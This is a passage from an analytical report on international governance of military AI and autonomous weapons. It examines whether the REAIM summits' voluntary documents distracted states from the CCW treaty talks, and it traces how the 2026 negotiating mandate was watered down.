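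For military AI as a whole, GC REAIM leaves open whether states should work towards a framework convention, the same type of treaty as the CCW, or build on the summits by adopting a soft-law framework with a mechanism for implementing it. The Commission also proposes a permanent dialogue, which would start from a yearly REAIM meeting and might move into the UN, with working groups on subjects including autonomous weapons.

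GC REAIM does not include a treaty on autonomous weapons in its core recommendations or its list of actions for policymakers. This is surprising, because in its submission to the UN earlier in 2025 it warned that swarms of anti-personnel autonomous weapons could become a new category of weapon of mass destruction.

The states at A Coruña were even more cautious. RSIS (2026) found only two of the five core recommendations in their text: basing military AI on ethical principles and international law, and adopting national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. They left out the nuclear agreement, the permanent dialogue and a proposed international network of experts.

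### How the summits could distract or help

The most direct form of distraction is substitution. A government under pressure to support a treaty could endorse a summit document instead and tell its critics that it is already acting. According to Blanchard and Goussac, some participants in the debate fear that states with modest ambitions will use any result, "no matter how lacklustre", in this way. Clear cases are hard to identify. The Dutch parliament called for binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2019, and four years later the Dutch government hosted the first REAIM summit. But a Dutch diplomat also chaired the Geneva talks, so the government had hardly abandoned efforts towards a treaty. Substitution can only do harm where pressure might otherwise have changed a government's position.

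Some officials told Blanchard and Goussac that their governments had stayed out of certain initiatives because they did not want those initiatives to take over the UN's role. States that were sceptical of making norms outside the UN typically gave REAIM as their example. A government can want to protect the UN's role without wanting a treaty.

The summits could also take diplomats' time away from the treaty. Geneva's disarmament calendar is crowded, and officials want to avoid duplicating work. A small foreign ministry with one expert on the subject cannot have that person attend a summit and prepare comments on the treaty text in the same week. That lost week could delay agreement, but it matters much less if one government is going to block the decision regardless.

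The remaining worry is that the summits legitimise current practice. When governments discuss how to use a targeting system responsibly, they may make it seem normal, especially if there is an exhibition next door. That would make it harder to argue for a ban. This is why Stop Killer Robots wanted the Seoul summit to address what was happening in Gaza. A summit that declared a particular use unacceptable would have the opposite effect.

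On the other hand, a shared vocabulary could save treaty negotiators work. If governments already agree on what a legal review or adequate human judgement involves, they can copy the wording into a treaty. This only works if they agree on what the words mean, since states can all accept a phrase because each reads it differently.

Voluntary norms could also help by building habits. An army that has pledged to test its systems, train its operators and keep audit trails would have less to change under a treaty that requires those things. However, it might also decide that its own procedures make a treaty unnecessary. Habit is more likely to help with the restrictions in a two-tier treaty than with the prohibitions, because practice in testing a weapon does not prepare an army to give it up.

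Voluntary norms might also lead to binding law. Officials generally told Blanchard and Goussac that political declarations can shape expectations and prepare the ground for a treaty. Several warned that governments sometimes treat declarations as endpoints, and that progress stalls without a clear route beyond them. Stop Killer Robots noted that neither of the first two REAIM documents recommended new legal safeguards, so a route to a treaty would have to come from elsewhere. In 2025, Blanchard and Goussac themselves judged that REAIM had made policymakers more aware of military AI, but that its results were still too general to have a normative effect.

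### More than two positions

Blanchard and Goussac also argue that the public debate misrepresents what governments think. They see a false dichotomy in the apparent split between states that want to negotiate a treaty and those that do not. In private, officials weighed how much a measure would change behaviour, who would join it, whether the timing was right and whether it fitted with other rules. Some would accept only a result that was strong in itself, while others thought that "something is better than nothing". Officials say little of this in Geneva, partly because speaking time is limited and partly because governments keep their policymaking confidential.

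States also have several options between a treaty and no action. They could publish agreed guidance on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, as the United Kingdom proposed in 2022. They could also set up a standing panel of experts, or report regularly on their national policies, as they do under the UN's programme on small arms. Blanchard and Goussac recommend that states pursue such measures alongside the Geneva talks. The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland funded their study, and the Netherlands has an obvious interest in the idea that both routes can continue together. That is no reason to dismiss the study's interviews, but they were confidential, so nobody can check how many governments held each view.

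If the argument is right, states that oppose a treaty might still agree to something useful, and supporters might settle for less. The paper acknowledges that such varied preferences could also make it harder for states to unite behind any single plan. The CCW also decides by consensus, so the position of the most reluctant government matters more than the range of opinion.

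## What the record from 2023 to 2026 shows

### Treaty supporters among REAIM's endorsers

If the summits draw governments away from a treaty, states that endorse REAIM documents should be less willing than others to negotiate one. Two lists allow a rough check. In September 2025, Brazil told the Geneva experts that 42 CCW parties were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the rolling text. Bruun and colleagues list all 42, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the 45 states that have endorsed the A Coruña document. Twenty-two states are on both lists.

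| List | States |
|---|---|
| Both (22) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Chile, Denmark, Ecuador, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Norway, Pakistan, Panama, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland |
| A Coruña document only (23) | Albania, Armenia, Australia, Canada, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Georgia, Ghana, Greece, Japan, Kenya, Malta, Morocco, Netherlands, Philippines, Romania, Senegal, Singapore, South Korea, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
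| 2025 statement only (20) | Angola, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Lesotho, Mexico, Montenegro, Mozambique, Nauru, New Zealand, Nigeria, North Macedonia, Palestine, Peru, Sierra Leone, Uruguay |

Just under half of the 45 A Coruña endorsers had joined the 2025 statement, compared with about a quarter (20 of 83) of the CCW's other parties. This assumes that all 45 endorsers are CCW parties, and if some are not, the gap is wider. REAIM's endorsers were therefore about twice as likely as the other parties to say they were ready to negotiate, the opposite of what we would expect if the simplest version of the distraction argument were right.

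That does not show that the summits increased their support. Eighteen of the 22 are European, and European governments may be more inclined to join both kinds of initiative. The statement also came five months before the A Coruña summit, so only the earlier summits could have influenced it.

The statement also does not go as far as supporting a treaty. In the written version submitted that November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating "an instrument" but did not say that the instrument should be binding, so a government that wanted only a political declaration could have signed.

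Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama are on both lists, and a year later they were four of the seven states that formally proposed negotiating a protocol. The other three were Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand, which, like Costa Rica, are only on the 2025 list. States could evidently lead the push for a treaty whether or not they had endorsed REAIM.

Critics of REAIM can find better support among the 23 states that endorsed only the A Coruña document. They include the Netherlands, South Korea, Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom, so Spain is the only host or co-host of a REAIM summit that joined the 2025 statement. But absence from the statement does not prove opposition. The Netherlands may not have joined because it was chairing the talks, and the Philippines did not join even though it co-sponsored the 2023 draft protocol with Costa Rica.

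*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring project of Stop Killer Robots, counts 46 states that were ready at the end of 2025 to negotiate on the basis of the text. Another 26 joined them in March 2026, a month after the A Coruña summit, and four more in September. Of these 76 states, 70 were CCW parties, a majority of the membership. The count includes group statements, such as one by the African parties, so some of these governments may hold the position less firmly than others. Even so, the summits did not stop the movement towards negotiations.

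### The expert report of September 2026

The Geneva experts finished their work on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. On the final day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that agreement was still in doubt. The experts nevertheless adopted a report by consensus, and it contained a set of elements for an instrument, as their mandate required.

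The chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this "a monumental result" at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, require human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law, and set out measures to reduce risk. Their wording on human control is closer to Austria's view of the law than to the American one, but the elements are not binding.

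Russia, the United States and some others also secured deep cuts to the text. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version dropped references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of the weapons. It also narrowed the text's scope from all international law to humanitarian law, a loss for Austria, which wanted a treaty to cover policing as well as war. The words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed too. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons depends on ideas like these, although in den Bosch said the text still required that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

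Austria told the preparatory meeting that the result was "quite below our expectations" and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted to negotiate from the text, and warned that another mandate for discussion would not settle anything. Russia wanted such a mandate. It saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and said the expert group should "remain a forum for discussions". The group recommended only that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

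### How the treaty mandate failed

In October, the seven states proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, then offered a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028. Opposition was already visible at the UN in New York on 29 October, when 163 states voted for a resolution urging negotiations on an instrument and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

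The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Schialer's plan nevertheless won the support of a clear majority, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put support for binding rules at 98 states. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then shrank:

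- By Thursday evening, the main provisions were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing humanitarian law, with further rules "where appropriate".
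- During the night, this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same thing without the presumption.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday, the text was down to negotiating, by consensus, an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

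The conference adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Løvold identifies Russia as the country that refused it and writes that the Russian head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The sessions were closed, so part of this account rests on what delegates said in the corridors.

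The change of verb probably mattered less than the loss of "protocol". In 2019, on a Russian initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. That committee knew from the start that it was drafting a treaty, and it produced one. The Geneva experts will have to argue again about whether they are drafting a treaty at all, and any party can still block one.

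Treaty supporters could have used the same veto to block the text. Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol, but the majority accepted such a mandate. The experts' existing mandate was running out, so blocking the text would have left the CCW with no agreed work on autonomous weapons. The Associated Press reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half empty.

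The Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), attributed the collapse to Russian objections. Løvold also blames the United States, because both countries had spent the week weakening the text. These accounts are compatible, since Russia appears to have forced the last change, but only after the majority had given up a guaranteed protocol to satisfy both governments. It is unknown whether the United States would have accepted "negotiate" if Russia had.

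Russia's role matters most to the argument about REAIM. The organisers did not invite Russia to the first summit, and it has not endorsed the A Coruña document, so it had no REAIM commitment to offer in place of a treaty. Russia would still have had a veto and its reasons to use it without the summits.

### The American, British, French and German positions

On 4 November, the United States had proposed that the expert group instead spend five more years developing a non-binding instrument, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). In its paper, the United States argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly, and that such rules would avoid a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified a treaty. It also said that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that armies could use autonomy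 to reduce the risk to civilians.

The proposed timetables count against the argument that voluntary texts are faster to produce. The seven states wanted a draft treaty in one year, while the United States wanted five years for a text that would not need ratification. A voluntary text might still be easier to revise later.

This is the clearest case of substitution in the record, since a government is openly offering voluntary rules in place of a treaty. It is much weaker evidence that REAIM caused the substitution. In 2022, before the first summit, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom proposed working from existing law. A State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that negotiating a binding instrument amid such deep disagreement was "likely to fail". In 2024, ten states, including these six, proposed draft articles based on humanitarian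 law (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). None of the ten joined the 2025 statement, although five later endorsed the A Coruña document.

The American position hardened, however. In 2023 the US spokesperson described clarifying existing law as the foundation on which states could later "responsibly develop" a treaty. By 2026 the United States was proposing a non-binding text as the end result and calling a treaty unnecessary. Officials who worry that voluntary declarations will take the place of a treaty could cite this change. But the US administration had changed in between, and the new one did not endorse the latest REAIM document either, so the summits do not obviously explain the shift.

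Reports on the European governments are harder to reconcile. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's reporting, France and Germany were among 50 states that called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate. The summary links this Ireland-led group to the plan for a draft protocol in 2027, but Løvold attributes that plan only to the seven states, which did not include France or Germany. France and Germany may have supported negotiations without supporting the one-year deadline. Both had already joined the 2025 statement, so they were clearly willing to negotiate something, but it is unclear whether they were committed to a binding result by a fixed date.

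The United Kingdom did not join the 50. At the September preparatory meeting it asked for a mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the experts' consensus, but it did not call for a binding instrument. Russia and the United States have vetoes in that body, so preserving consensus in practice limits the mandate to terms both will accept. France, Germany and the United Kingdom have all endorsed the A Coruña document but took different positions on the mandate, another sign that REAIM membership does not determine a government's view of a treaty.

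### Keeping the major powers in

The United States and China both refused the voluntary text at A Coruña, which counts against the claim that such texts attract governments that would refuse a treaty. Waldersee's report includes no official reason from either government. The transatlantic tension that delegates described in the report might help explain the American refusal, but hardly the Chinese one.

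Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which each country would gain from shared limits but fears being the only one to observe them. He said Russia and China were moving very fast. By this account, a voluntary text is weak because it gives a government no assurance that its rivals will keep to the same limits. A treaty offers more assurance, but only about rivals that join it and whose compliance others can check.

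Another possibility is that the documents became too specific. China supported the general Call to Action in 2023 but refused the more detailed Blueprint in 2024. The United States accepted the Blueprint but refused the still more practical A Coruña text. This fits Yasmin Afina's remark about unease over concrete policies. If specificity was the reason, major powers may support voluntary texts mainly when those texts require little of them. But two governments and three summits are too few to establish a pattern, and the American refusal also followed the change of administration.

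All three powers have stayed in the CCW, which could still produce a binding protocol, although its most recent one dates from 2003. Russia called it the best platform for discussing autonomous weapons and said that discussing them elsewhere would be counterproductive. China said it supported the continuous development of rules there and hoped for a mutually acceptable mandate reached by consensus. The three have probably stayed despite the possibility of binding law because each of them can block it.

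### Does legal form change conduct?

Treaty supporters assume that armies respect legal obligations more than political promises. Earlier agreements on other weapons offer some evidence on this, but none allows a clean comparison.

In 2022, states adopted a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, promising to restrict their use or refrain from it "as appropriate". Three years later, the ICRC's *Statement to the First Committee* (2025) reported that heavy explosive weapons in cities were still causing civilian harm "on a shockingly large scale", and called for action to turn a "record of good intentions" into real protection. The declaration has not solved the problem, but it may have had some effect, since nobody knows how many civilians would have died without it. Some of the armies causing the harm belong to states that never endorsed the declaration, such as Russia,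 and a treaty would not have bound those states either.

Willing states negotiated the legally binding bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. In the same statement, the ICRC says it is well documented that humanitarian disarmament "treaties and commitments" save lives, but it gives no figures, and its claim covers political commitments as well as law.

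The treaties banning cluster munitions and landmines have both recently lost support. By October 2025, one state had left the cluster munitions treaty, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine had announced that they would withdraw from the landmine ban or suspend it. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) attributes the European withdrawals to Russian threats. The landmine ban was legally binding, but these governments still moved to leave or suspend it once they believed they needed the weapon to defend themselves.

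The withdrawals also suggest that the treaty had been restraining the states that left. A government that did not take the ban seriously could have laid mines without withdrawing. Withdrawal requires formal notice and an explanation to the other parties, so the ICRC and other critics can object before any mines are laid, whereas a state can stop following a political declaration without telling anyone.

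Finland, one of the six, is also among the 42 parties that declared themselves ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons, so a state can leave one weapons treaty and still work on another. But the same pressure could recur if willing states now negotiate a treaty outside the CCW and Russia stays out, because its neighbours would have to decide whether to give up weapons that Russia keeps. Russia opposes any new restrictions on autonomous weapons, and campaigners and journalists already report their use in the war in Ukraine.
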